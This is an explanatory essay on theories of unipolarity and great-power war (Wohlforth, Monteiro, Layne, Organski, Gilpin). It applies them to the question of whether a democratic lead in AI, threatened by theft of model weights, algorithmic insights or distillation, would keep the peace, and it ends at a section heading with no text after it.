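# Unipolar Stability and the Case for a Lasting Democratic Lead in AI

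## What do unipolarity, preponderance and an AI lead mean?

Unipolarity is a condition of international politics in which only one state is a great power. Most scholars who use the word are referring to the position of the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. Some of them, most notably the political scientist William Wohlforth, argue that a lead as large as the American one makes war among the strongest states less likely. A similar argument has since entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, argues that democracies have to lead in developing and deploying AI and should stop making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

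How much losing such a lead would matter depends on whether the lead would keep the peace. If it would, a spy who copies an American model and carries it to China removes a safeguard against war as well as doing commercial harm. If the lead instead alarms the side that is behind, and pushes it to arm, look for allies or strike before it falls further back, the same theft would matter less and might even help by evening things out. Scholars of great-power politics have argued over versions of both views for decades, but they have not always meant the same thing by "power" or "stability", and "lead" is no clearer in the debate about AI.

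### Poles and preponderance

A pole is a state strong enough to count among the great powers of its time, as both the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1960. *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, gives the usual test, which comes from the theorist Kenneth Waltz. A pole has an especially large share of the resources that states use to achieve their ends, and it excels in every component of capability: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might and the competence of its institutions. Systems are named for their number of poles. Europe just before the First World War was multipolar because it had several poles, the Cold War system was bipolar because it had two, and the system of the 1990s was unipolar because it had one.

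Unipolarity depends on relative capabilities, and real systems only approximate the pure types. Ikenberry and colleagues call a system unipolar when one state's overall share of capabilities puts it plainly in a class of its own. In 2009, by their figures, the United States produced about 23 percent of world output at current prices and accounted for 43 percent of world military spending, while China accounted for roughly 7 percent of each. That was a clear case of unipolarity, but the figures are no longer current, and whether the world is still unipolar is now in dispute.

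Preponderance is a lead in power so large that no rival could expect to beat the leader in a war or a long competition. For example, Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), rated the American navy superior to all the world's other ocean-going navies combined. Parity means that two rivals are roughly equal, as the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear arms by the 1970s. Scholars disagree about how broad a preponderance has to be. Ikenberry and colleagues require it in all the relevant categories of capability. Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), emphasizes military power and accepts that the United States could remain the only great power even if other states overtook its economy.

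Monteiro defines a unipolar system as one in which even the preponderant state does not control the others. Its states are legally equal, unlike in an empire such as Rome's, where the centre rules other societies and plays them off against one another. The system is also anarchical, meaning that the leader's power is incomplete and other states keep real freedom of action, especially on matters they care about more than the leader does. If the leader grew strong enough to control the external behaviour of every other state, Monteiro would call it a hegemon, and he says his theory would no longer apply. Ikenberry and colleagues make a slightly different distinction. They use unipolarity to describe who holds the material resources, and hegemony and empire to describe political relationships, so a state can hold most of the resources and still fail to get its way.

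Monteiro also requires that the single great power face no competitor. Napoleonic France does not qualify because it was no match for Britain at sea. By this definition, the world was also not unipolar from 1945 to 1949, even though only the United States had the atomic bomb, because the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass.

The leader in a unipolar system also cannot safely attack any state it likes. Monteiro uses "major power" for a state that cannot project force as the leader does but has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. He puts every nuclear-armed state except the United States in this class, including China and North Korea. If there is only one great power, the claim that unipolarity prevents great-power war is true merely by definition. The definition leaves open the more substantive question of whether war becomes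 less likely between the leader and a state like China.

### How a weaker state may respond

Balancing means countering a stronger state. A state balances internally by building up its own capabilities, as the Soviet Union did when it developed an atomic bomb after 1945. It balances externally by finding allies, as France and Russia did against Germany in the 1890s. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger state, as Italy did when it joined Germany's war in June 1940, with France close to defeat.

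Which of these a government chooses depends partly on cost. Wohlforth expects weaker states to bandwagon as long as balancing is too costly, in a passage that Monteiro quotes as the core of the case for unipolar peace. A state that steals a rival's technology can balance internally at lower cost, so the more it can steal, the less prohibitive balancing becomes.

Two further ideas explain how states that do not want a war can end up in one. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds. For example, if a government builds missile defences to protect its cities, its rival becomes less sure it could retaliate and builds more missiles. In a commitment problem, a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. A rising state may sincerely offer to respect its neighbour's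 border, but it cannot bind the government it will have in twenty years, so the neighbour may prefer to fight now.

An AI lead could set off either process. The trailing side (here, China) may see systems that the leader built for defence as preparations for attack. It may also doubt any promise about how the leader would behave once its advantage had grown. If the lead shrinks, the leader has the same doubt about how its rival will behave after catching up.

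### The two meanings of stability

When Waltz wrote about the stability of a bipolar world in 1964, he used "stability" to mean both that a system lasted and that adjustment within it was peaceful. By 1979 he had dropped peace from the definition and kept only durability, and in 1993 he described the earlier conflation as a mistake he had since corrected. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, adapted Waltz's title, returned to his original definition, and argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. Monteiro found the word so compromised by this history that he stopped using it in his article.

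Monteiro separates durability from peacefulness because he concludes in his book that a unipolar world can last a long time and still produce frequent wars, mostly between the leader and minor powers or among the minor powers. A distribution of power can also be peaceful but brief. Evidence for one property is therefore not evidence for the other, so it helps to say which one is at issue.

The distinction matters for AI because a plan to keep China from catching up is mainly a plan for durability. Tighter security and fewer chip sales might make a lead last, but convincing evidence that they would does not show that war would be less likely in the meantime. War could even be more likely, if the measures that preserve the lead are the ones that most alarm the side behind.

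### What a rival can take from an AI developer

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it on large amounts of data and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. RAND, a US policy research organization, defines frontier models in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. The frontier therefore moves, and a model that was on it two years ago may not be on it today.

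Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, which is the processing power that specialized chips supply. A rival gains something different from obtaining each of these inputs or the finished model.

Stolen weights give the most immediate return. RAND calls weights the crown jewels of an AI organization's work because they embody the developer's entire investment in the other inputs. To use the model, a thief needs only two other things: enough compute to run it, which is far less than training took, and the architecture, which is the structure of the model before training begins. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case by 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

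Stolen know-how takes longer to yield benefits than stolen model weights, but it may be more valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It argues that stolen weights give a thief one model to use, whereas a stolen insight adds to the capacity to build many. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole this method before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model trained afterwards. An insight is of little use, however, to a thief who lacks the compute, data and engineers to apply it.

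This difference also affects how long stolen models and insights keep their value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A copied model stays the same while the field advances, so a thief who relies on copying models has to keep stealing to keep up. Some insights also lose their value within weeks, but others remain useful for years.

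Distillation, which requires no break-in, means training one model on the outputs of another so that it reproduces some of the other's abilities without needing its weights. Developers routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can try it on a competitor's public service by sending many questions and collecting the answers, and US companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. The rival gets an approximation, usually best on the kinds of task it asked about, and has to supply its own starting model and the compute to train it.

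Compute is the hardest of these to steal because it is physical. A file can be copied repeatedly at almost no cost while the original stays in place, but a data centre needs chips, electricity and buildings. Smugglers can move chips across a border, and companies can rent them abroad, but getting more compute this way still requires more chips.

Levelling here means theft or unauthorized copying that brings the trailing side's AI close to the leader's. It includes stolen weights, stolen insights and unauthorized distillation, but not a rival's own research or its use of models that a developer has chosen to publish.

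### A model lead and a power lead

A country has a model lead when its best AI systems are more capable than anyone else's. It has a power lead when it commands more of the resources that states use to coerce, defend and persuade. A country can have a model lead without a power lead, and only a power lead matters for the theory of unipolar peace. The test for whether a state is a pole includes economic capacity, military might, territory and natural resources. A better model is at most one contribution to the first two and adds nothing to the others. The theory is also about a single state, while the AI proposals usually concern democracies as a group.

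Countries with equally good models can also remain unequal in power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a commentary from spring 2025, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within months, but argued that America's larger advantage was its total compute. A country with many times more chips can run many more copies of its models and put them to work in more laboratories, companies and military staffs. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a defence of the group's own forecast, applies this reasoning to theft. In its scenario, China steals both model weights and algorithmic secrets but never fully closes the gap because it lacks enough compute. The scenario proves nothing by itself, but it describes a coherent possibility in which China matches American models without matching American power.

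A country with weaker models can also gain more power from AI than their ability would suggest. JPMorganChase, the American bank, describes the United States as betting on frontier models and China as betting on the wide deployment of cheaper models that are good enough for the job. According to *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, AI in Chinese factories generates industrial data that improve the models, and American limits on chip exports do little to interrupt this. If that is right, a country could trail on every test of model ability and still gain industrial strength faster than the leader.

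War is an even harder test. A critic of Wohlforth and his co-author Stephen Brooks, writing in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), argues that a country needs enough "good enough" technology to influence major international decisions, and doubts that the American technological lead would be decisive in a war with China. The critic is discussing technology in general, and someone who expects AI to transform everything else could reply that AI is a special case. If AI systems came to do most of the work of scientists, engineers and weapons designers, a lead in models would in time become a lead in nearly everything those people produce. Much of the case for a lasting democratic lead depends on this happening before the other side catches up.

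If Beijing expects its rival's AI models to give that rival overwhelming power, it has reason to act while the two sides are still close, even if the expectation is wrong.

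## Why might one dominant state prevent great-power war?

States rarely start a war or a long rivalry that they expect to lose. Wohlforth based his 1999 case for unipolar peace on this point. Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany both fought to lead Europe, with some chance of succeeding. In a unipolar system, no other major power can adopt a policy that depends on defeating the leader, so states do not compete for leadership as long as the gap in power lasts.

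The other major powers might still fight one another. Japan and China, for example, could start an arms race even if neither hoped to overtake the United States. Wohlforth argued that the leader has the means and the motive to settle such competition, mainly through its alliances. If the United States protects Japan, Japan does not need forces large enough to alarm China. Japan's dependence also gives the United States influence it can use to press for cooperation on other matters.

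Wohlforth expected weaker states to side with the dominant power as long as balancing against it was too difficult, and they did very little balancing in the 1990s. In a chapter for *America Unrivaled* (2002), edited by G. John Ikenberry, he showed that most major powers cut their military spending after the Soviet collapse. Russia, China, India and several European states announced partnerships with one another, but none of these pooled nearly enough strength to match the United States. The clearest exception to the spending cuts in his figures is China, whose estimated military spending rose from $14 billion in 1995 to $23 billion in 2000, still only a twelfth of the American total.

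### Rank as a cause of war

Ten years later Wohlforth added an argument about status. *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009) disputes the assumption that people mainly pursue tangible ends such as security and prosperity. People also care about their rank for its own sake, and Wohlforth thinks the leaders of major powers do too.

States can all become more prosperous at once, but one can rise in rank only if another falls. When several states have similar capabilities, each can plausibly claim the higher place, and a small dispute can turn into a test of who outranks whom. The Crimean War of 1853 grew partly out of a quarrel between France and Russia over which of them would protect Christian holy places in Ottoman territory. When one state is clearly ahead, the others may still want a higher rank, but they have little hope of winning it through confrontation. Wohlforth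 was challenging a consensus that a return to two or more poles would not bring back the danger of great-power war.

Lower-ranked states can resent even a clear hierarchy. Samuel Huntington, in *The Lonely Superpower* (1999), judged that the other major powers felt threatened by American ambitions and would have preferred a multipolar world. He and Wohlforth could both be right, since a government can resent its position and still see no point in fighting over it. But if the major powers held back only because they were too weak to challenge the United States, their resentment would start to matter once the gap in power closed. The evidence does not settle how much of their restraint came from unipolarity. A later version of Wohlforth's article, in a volume by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2012), acknowledges that many scholars doubt whether unipolarity caused the low level of military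 competition that accompanied it.

### Why Wohlforth expected the lead to last

A dominant state would do little for peace if its dominance soon provoked an alliance strong enough to end it. Wohlforth argues, in his chapter in Ikenberry's volume, that such balancing has a poor record even in Europe, where the theory originated. By May 1811, France had defeated five coalitions in fifteen years of war. Austria and Prussia had become its satellites, and Russia, the only empire besides Britain that could have resisted, was working with Napoleon against the British. The sixth coalition succeeded only after Napoleon had invaded Russia and other governments had learned from events there and in Spain that France was weaker than they had thought.

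Balancing often fails, partly because a state that stays out of a coalition still benefits if the coalition wins, so each state has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Governments also tend to worry more about their neighbours than about the overall distribution of power. Russia, for example, cooperated with France in part because Britain opposed its ambitions in the Ottoman Empire. Finally, an alliance that could stop a very strong state requires its members to give up much of their freedom of action, and many would rather keep it.

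If the strongest state's share of power is large enough, balancing against it becomes too difficult and expensive for other states. Wohlforth calls this level the unipolar threshold. Above it, he argues, a bigger lead makes the system more secure instead of provoking resistance. A leader can therefore also lose some ground without much effect if it stays above the threshold, and Wohlforth thought the United States could decline relative to the other great powers for many decades without losing its role. By this reasoning, the theft of an AI model would endanger the peace only if it helped China become strong enough for balancing to be feasible.

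Wohlforth gives no figure for where that point lies. His benchmark is Napoleonic France, which he thinks crossed the threshold for a few years, and he estimates that the United States would need to be only slightly stronger relative to its rivals than France was. His argument is also partly circular. He defines a unipolar system as one in which balancing is too burdensome, so it is close to true by definition that states in such a system will not balance. Evidence can still test his claim that the American lead was large enough to meet that definition.

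He measured the lead mainly by economic output and military spending. For the eighteenth century, he used population and numbers of soldiers instead. Around 2000, the United States accounted for the following shares of the totals for the seven most powerful states:

| Measure | American share |
|---|---|
| Economic output | 43% |
| High-technology production | 40% |
| All research and development | 50% |
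| Military spending | 55% |
| Military research and development | 80% |

The United States achieved these figures while spending only 3 to 4 percent of its GDP on the military. Earlier leading states had been either great commercial and naval powers or great land powers, but Wohlforth judged that none had been both.

Wohlforth also used an index of how unevenly the great powers share their capabilities. It divides the standard deviation of their shares by its highest possible value, which gives 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. The seven powers' military spending in 2000 gives a value of about 0.5. For the six strongest states, the index reached its peacetime peak around 1948 to 1952, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both far stronger than any other state. Wohlforth thinks that memories of this period led people to expect too much of the United States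 in the 1990s and to see multipolarity whenever a smaller country defied it.

Geography lowers the threshold further. Two oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, which all lie in or around Eurasia. If one of them builds up its forces to match America's, it threatens its neighbours first, and they are likely to arm or seek American help before the build-up does much to constrain the United States. France and Germany had no such protection when they tried to dominate Europe, because every state they threatened was close by.

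### What two older theories predict when the gap closes

A. F. K. Organski linked preponderance to peace long before Wohlforth did. He set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958) and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their account, a dominant state and its supporters maintain an international order that benefits them. Power shifts mainly because countries industrialize at different times. When a large, poor country develops, its strength grows from within, and other states can do little to stop that growth.

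Organski and Kugler expect peace while the dominant state is far ahead. They see the greatest danger when a challenger catches up and is also dissatisfied with the existing division of territory, influence and rights. The United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war, which power transition theorists explain by saying that the Americans were largely content with the order Britain led.

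Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) explains peace and war by what states expect to gain and lose. The victor in a major war sets rules that suit it, and other states follow them because they benefit from the resulting trade and security or fear the consequences of refusing. Over time, the leader finds the order more expensive to maintain while its military and economic techniques spread to other countries. The rules then reflect a distribution of power that no longer exists, and a rising state may decide that it would gain more than it would lose by changing them. Gilpin thought war had usually resolved this mismatch, though a declining leader could cut its commitments instead. It might also attack the rising state while it still had the advantage.

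In these theories, as in Wohlforth's, a closing gap is dangerous, but the remedies differ. If Wohlforth is right, peace depends mostly on the size of the lead, so the leader should try to preserve it. If Organski and Kugler are right, a concession that made the challenger more satisfied could do as much for peace as a larger lead. In Gilpin's account, the danger may also come from the leader, and it can arise well before the two are equal. Scholars have tested whether the historical record supports these predictions, comparing them with competing models of how states bargain.

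### Did new poles rise?

In the early 1990s, Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne expected unipolarity to give way quickly to multipolarity, the opposite of Wohlforth's forecast. They argued that other states cannot be sure how a much stronger state will use its power and will therefore try to offset it. Waltz considered unipolarity the least durable distribution of power.

In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne conceded that both of them had been wrong. They had underestimated how strongly second-tier powers would be drawn to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. They had also missed that internal problems kept Russia, China, Germany and Japan from taking the Soviet Union's place, and that resisting an established leader is harder than stopping a rising one. Wohlforth's side accepted much of this history. In *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), Brooks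 and Wohlforth's account of the 1990s included the Soviet collapse, Russia's accelerating decline and Japan's stagnation. The American lead therefore owed something to other countries' misfortunes, which might not last.

Layne still thought that a dominant state gives others a reason to build up their strength, and he suggested that China's rise might be starting to fulfil the original prediction. He described China's strategy as "economic prebalancing", in which a state closes the economic and technological gap first and delays an arms build-up that could provoke the leader too early. If he was right, the absence of an arms race did not show that China had accepted American dominance. However, his version of the theory is hard to refute because it predicts that a balance will return but sets no date.

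The gap between the United States and China has narrowed a great deal since 2006. That year, the American economy was five times the size of China's at current prices, and American military spending was more than ten times China's, according to *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009). By 2023, the American economy was only about 1.4 times as large and the American military budget about three times as large, according to *The Long Unipolar Moment?* A reader of the early unipolarity literature would have expected less convergence. Most of it came from China's own growth rather than from an alliance against the United States.

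Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, nevertheless argued that the United States was still safely ahead of China and far ahead of everyone else. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson disagreed, arguing that great powers have never needed to match the strongest state. Austria-Hungary in 1914 and the Soviet Union during the Cold War were both much weaker than the leading state, but historians still count them as poles. In Shifrinson's view, a pole needs enough resources to influence other leading states in peacetime and to make a good showing against them in war, and China meets this test. As further evidence, he pointed out that US officials say they can no longer meet all their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and that they are trying to recruit India and Japan against China.

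Brooks and Wohlforth replied that a test this easy would classify every system as multipolar. Iran and North Korea have passed it since the 1990s, and Ukraine passes it now. Brooks and Wohlforth prefer to measure the size of America's military, economic and technological lead, a standard they say they have applied consistently for two decades.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as a pole, but Brooks and Wohlforth also concede that the present system is only "partial unipolarity", unlike the total unipolarity that followed the Soviet collapse. The change matters for peace because, they say, China and Russia were then unwilling to mount even minimal challenges to the status quo and are now prepared to test the United States. Both can succeed against small targets, as Russia did in Crimea. So by Wohlforth's own account, the restraint he described in 1999 has weakened, even if the United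 States is still the only pole.

In the same exchange, the political scientist Robert Keohane doubts that we can learn much about the risk of war with China from the overall balance of power. He thinks a war would most likely grow out of a particular dispute, and that the United States can deter an attack on Japan more easily than one on Taiwan. Brooks and Wohlforth agree that polarity alone does not prevent major war.

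### The conditions for a peaceful lead

Wohlforth's argument depends on a lead in every element of power. A leader with only one great strength encourages its rivals to compete elsewhere and to insist that other strengths matter more. In his chapter in Ikenberry's volume, Wohlforth argues that such strategies lose credibility when the leader is ahead in everything, and that other states then find it easier to accept the leader's role as legitimate. A country with a large lead in AI but a weaker industrial base would not get this benefit. China could concede that American models were better and still see itself as the stronger power because of its factories, shipyards or missiles.

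The leader also has to stay involved in other regions. Wohlforth believed no alliance would form against the United States whether it kept its forces abroad or brought them home. But he was less sure about relations among the other major powers, and warned that an American withdrawal could set off an arms race between Japan and China. This is why, in 1999, he named American disengagement as the main threat to the system. Brooks and Wohlforth still hold that without American leadership more states would have nuclear weapons and great-power war would be more likely, though this is a judgment about a world nobody has observed.

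American engagement has become less predictable since then. *Mid-Decade Great Power Geostrategic Dynamics* (2025), a chapter from the US National Defense University's press, describes a shift under the Trump administration towards using military and economic pressure to extract gains from partners as well as rivals. Such a leader can be deeply involved in other regions without giving weaker states the protection that Wohlforth assumes.

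Finally, the leader has to be content with the status quo. Wohlforth thought American dominance was hard to overturn partly because it was already the established order, so any coalition against it would be trying to change the settlement rather than defend it. He acknowledged that the United States had expanded into areas of Central Europe and Asia that Moscow once controlled, to Russia's dismay. Layne argues that such expansion is to be expected, because a dominant state has to keep pushing down potential rivals to stay dominant. Monteiro thinks a dominant state can keep its position for a long time without doing this, but only if it stays engaged and accommodates China's economic growth. A plan to hold back Chinese technology to preserve the lead is hard to reconcile with that advice.

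Other states have few ways to force a dominant power to be content. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Brooks and Wohlforth looked for strong external constraints on American power in each of the main theories of international relations and found little evidence that they mattered. If they are right, weaker states have to rely largely on the dominant state's own restraint.

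## How peaceful was American unipolarity, and for whom?

In the two decades after the Cold War, the United States fought four wars against other states: over Kuwait in 1991, over Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003. None of its opponents was a major power. Monteiro wrote *Unrest Assured* to explain why the American military was so busy in a world that Wohlforth called peaceful. He accepts that great powers cannot fight one another when only one exists, and that the major powers were unlikely to fight the United States for its leading position. But these are only two of the six possible pairings of great, major and minor powers. Monteiro compares the neglect of the other four to a mistake made during the Cold War, when scholars took the low risk of war between the superpowers to mean that the whole system was peaceful, overlooking the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

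### Why a weak state might resist

Monteiro defines a minor power as any state that could not deter an attack by the leader. In practice, he counts states without nuclear weapons, including Iraq, Iran and even Japan. During the Cold War, a minor power threatened by one side could often turn to the other. When Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt in 1956, the Soviet Union threatened to retaliate, and the United States urged its allies to pull back. By 1990 the Soviet Union was withdrawing from this role. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."

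Monteiro calls the position of minor powers under unipolarity "extreme self-help." All states live without a world government and have to guess at one another's intentions, and minor powers have always been too weak to deter a great power on their own. Unipolarity is the only system in which they also have no other great power to ally with. The leader's intentions are also harder to predict, because no rival limits what it can do.

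Most minor powers accommodate the leader, as Wohlforth expected. This is riskier for them than for a nuclear-armed state, which could survive if the leader turned hostile. Some also have reason to refuse, because the leader keeps order in a region through local allies, who often have old quarrels with their neighbours, and its protection preserves a regional balance that those neighbours dislike. A government that sees little worth keeping in the status quo will take greater risks to change it. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, knowing that their opponents were stronger. Wohlforth thought every state would lose too much by balancing against the leader, but Monteiro thinks the losses from balancing, compared with those from bandwagoning, vary among weak states, and that a few will resist.

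A state that resists the leader cannot match its army. It can improve its conventional defences, but nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike would protect it much better. The leader has strong reasons to object. Once a hostile regime has such weapons, other states can no longer safely overthrow it, and getting it to give them up is almost impossible. Neighbours may start an arms race, and the new nuclear state could become the first member of a larger coalition against the leader.

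This creates a commitment problem on both sides. The weak state cannot convincingly promise to stay disarmed, and the leader cannot convincingly promise to leave a disarmed enemy alone. The leader may therefore start a preventive war before its opponent becomes too strong. The weak state may fight even if it expects to lose, because giving in would guarantee the outcome it fears.

### How the leader's strategy changes the wars

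Monteiro divides the status quo into three parts: borders, states' international alignments, and the global distribution of power. A leader practises defensive dominance if it tries to preserve all three, offensive dominance if it tries to change any of them in its own favour, and disengagement if it leaves other states to change them as they like. A leader can combine these strategies. Between 1990 and 2001, the United States defended the status quo almost everywhere but largely withdrew from Africa after leaving Somalia in 1994.

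Even defensive dominance can lead to war. A weak state may start a nuclear programme, as described above, or make a small change to see whether the dominant state will tolerate it. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990 convinced that the United States would not oppose him. His belief was understandable, since American leaders themselves were unsure whether to intervene. Serbia's leaders similarly misjudged how much violence in Kosovo the United States would accept. They hoped that Russia would help them once NATO began bombing, but by mid-May 1999 Russia was pressing them to accept NATO's terms.

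A war of this kind can also distract the leader from disputes elsewhere. The only war between major powers in Monteiro's period, between India and Pakistan in the Kargil district of Kashmir, began in May 1999 while the United States was fighting over Kosovo. Monteiro says his theory would have predicted this timing, but he notes that Pakistan had planned such an operation years earlier, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

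Under offensive dominance, the leader makes demands that a weak regime cannot accept without endangering its own survival. Monteiro's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Saddam expected France or Russia to prevent the war, or American casualties to end it. China, France and Russia opposed the invasion at the United Nations but did little to stop it. The war was fought partly to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, but it gave other states a stronger reason to want them. Two weeks after the fall of Baghdad, North Korea told American officials that it had nuclear weapons.

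Disengagement would keep the leader out of most wars but leave other states freer to fight one another. Each region would become a small, separate system, and major powers might go to war within it. To get peace for itself, the leader would have to withdraw from every region outside its own, end its alliances and bring its forces home. If it withdrew only partly, weak states would still have to prepare for its return. The United States has never tried full withdrawal, so there is no evidence for this part of the theory.

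### Counting the wars

Monteiro supports his argument by counting wars between states since 1816. He uses great-power years as his unit, so a year with seven great powers counts as seven great-power years.

| System | Great-power years | Of which at war | Share at war | Wars | Wars per great-power year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolarity (1816–1945) | 791 | 143 | 18% | 33 | 4.2% |
| Bipolarity (1946–1989) | 88 | 14 | 16% | 3 | 3.4% |
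| Unipolarity (1990–2011) | 22 | 13 | 59% | 4 | 18.2% |

The last row covers one country over 22 years and four wars. With one war fewer, the rate would fall from 18.2 percent to about 14 percent. By Monteiro's dates, the war in Afghanistan alone covers 11 of the 13 years at war. He says that his cases do not systematically test the theory, because the unipolar period is too short and the United States pursued dominance throughout it.

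The 59 percent figure also depends on counting the long occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as wars between states. In the four wars he counts, American forces fought another government's army in only four of the 22 years (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003). That is 18 percent, the same figure as for multipolarity.

Monteiro's comparison also depends on his choice of unit. He describes the rate in the last column as the chance that a war involving a great power would break out in a given year, but he divides by great-power years. Dividing the same numbers of wars by calendar years gives about 25 percent for multipolarity, 7 percent for bipolarity and 18 percent for unipolarity, which makes the unipolar period more warlike than the Cold War but less so than the multipolar period before it. Calendar years are the better unit for measuring how often such wars break out, though Monteiro's is better for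 measuring how often a typical great power fights. His table is good evidence that the United States fought often after 1990, but weak evidence that unipolarity is the most warlike kind of system.

### Wohlforth's reply

In a review of the article, Wohlforth (2012) conceded that his original argument covered only the major powers. He agreed that unipolarity could not fully explain the low level of conflict among them, which also depended on the leader's choice to provide security in their regions.

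But Wohlforth rejected Monteiro's claim that unipolarity was not peaceful, calling it "The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." In support, he listed several measures, including the number of wars, the number of people killed and any one person's chance of dying in organized violence. He thought Monteiro had chosen the only measures that pointed the other way, and that they were a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". Wohlforth was writing a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so his verdict applies to the period he and Monteiro were discussing and not necessarily to the years since.

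A fall in deaths during a unipolar period does not show that unipolarity caused it. Monteiro had already pointed out that the effect of polarity is hard to separate from other causes, such as the American decision to build a military that relies on expensive equipment to keep casualties low. Wohlforth's measures describe the whole world better than Monteiro's, but they are no better at identifying a cause.

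Wohlforth also doubted that Monteiro's theory fitted the wars it was meant to explain. He found it hard to connect its reasoning to the behaviour of the Taliban, al-Qaeda and the White House before the war in Afghanistan. Both Afghanistan and Iraq soon had internationally recognized governments that accepted American help against insurgents. A theory about the incentives of states explains little about these two campaigns against insurgents, which by Wohlforth's estimate accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990.

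He also thought Monteiro should have compared unipolarity more closely with other systems. Weak states could rarely rely on a great power's protection in any period, and alliances can spread or prolong a war. Many scholars think superpower rivalry made regional wars deadlier during the Cold War. If so, minor powers may have lost less from the Soviet Union's collapse than Monteiro assumes.

The two also disagreed about whether the pattern would continue. Monteiro expected frequent conflict as long as American power remained preponderant. Wohlforth thought unipolarity permitted these interventions but did not require them, so American leaders could learn to avoid them. They had turned to proxy wars and covert operations after Korea and Vietnam, even though the system remained bipolar, and he thought Iraq might have a similar effect.

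### What Monteiro's book changed

The article took the leader's advantage as given. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro also asks how long such an advantage can last, and argues that this depends on nuclear weapons. Without them, states protect themselves by matching the strongest state's forces, so a large lead tends not to last. A nuclear arsenal can protect even a much weaker state, so it has less need to match the leader's conventional forces. But if the leader tries to hold back a rising power's economy, that state has a reason to build up its forces well beyond what deterrence requires.

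His advice changed as well. In the article, he called disengagement the best strategy for a leader that mainly wanted to stay out of wars. In the book, he recommends "defensive accommodation", which combines defensive dominance with room for other economies to grow, and he accepts that this will mean frequent wars against minor powers. He argues that the United States loses little in such wars compared with what it gains from its position. In 1991, it lost 148 people in combat while driving the world's fifth-largest army out of Kuwait. This calculation leaves out the losses of the countries it fights.

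Reviewers examined these arguments in a roundtable by Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015). Layne agreed that unipolarity is not peaceful but suggested simpler reasons. A state with overwhelming force and no rival to restrain it is easily tempted to use that force. It may also fight over places of little value to convince its allies that it would keep its promises.

Layne was less convinced by the book's account of nuclear weapons. He argued that if the fear of nuclear war stops a major power from challenging a restrained leader, it should also stop that power from challenging an aggressive one. Monteiro replied that the danger of escalation prevents a challenge only under certain conditions, and that a state whose growth is under threat has more at stake. His reply is coherent, but it makes the leader's economic policy almost as important to the theory as the nuclear deterrent.

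Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, questioned the link between unipolarity and the spread of nuclear weapons. He pointed out that no state had started a nuclear weapons programme since 1991, and that Iraq, Iran and North Korea had begun theirs during the Cold War. A weak state with a powerful enemy wants nuclear weapons however many great powers there are. A leading state without a great-power rival also has less reason to care what happens in distant minor states. If Beckley is right, unipolarity makes it easier for the leading state to attack a weak one but explains less about why it would want to.

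His colleague Jeffrey Taliaferro asked why so few minor powers resist if all of them live in extreme self-help. He also asked why the United States attacked Iraq in 2003 rather than Iran, which was growing stronger and had an active nuclear programme. He thought an answer would have to consider what happened inside governments as well as the distribution of power.

Monteiro's response in the exchange with Wohlforth and colleagues was more cautious than his article. He argued that the leader's strategy affects the type of conflict but not its level, and that it is hard to show that unipolarity makes the world more peaceful than other systems. He allowed that the net effect of the Soviet collapse on world peace may be impossible to establish. This position is easier to defend than his earlier statement that unipolarity was the most conflict-prone system.

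It is also compatible with most of Wohlforth's findings. Between 1990 and 2011, no major power fought the United States and war killed relatively few people worldwide, yet the United States repeatedly fought states that could not deter it. A large lead can therefore bring peace among the strongest states while leaving weaker states open to attack by the leader.

In Monteiro's theory, only states with a nuclear deterrent are safe from attack by the leader. He accepts that new technology might one day make nuclear weapons obsolete. If the leader alone had that technology, today's major powers would be in roughly the same position as Iraq in 1990, with the same reasons to resist.

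## Is a large power gap safer than an even balance?

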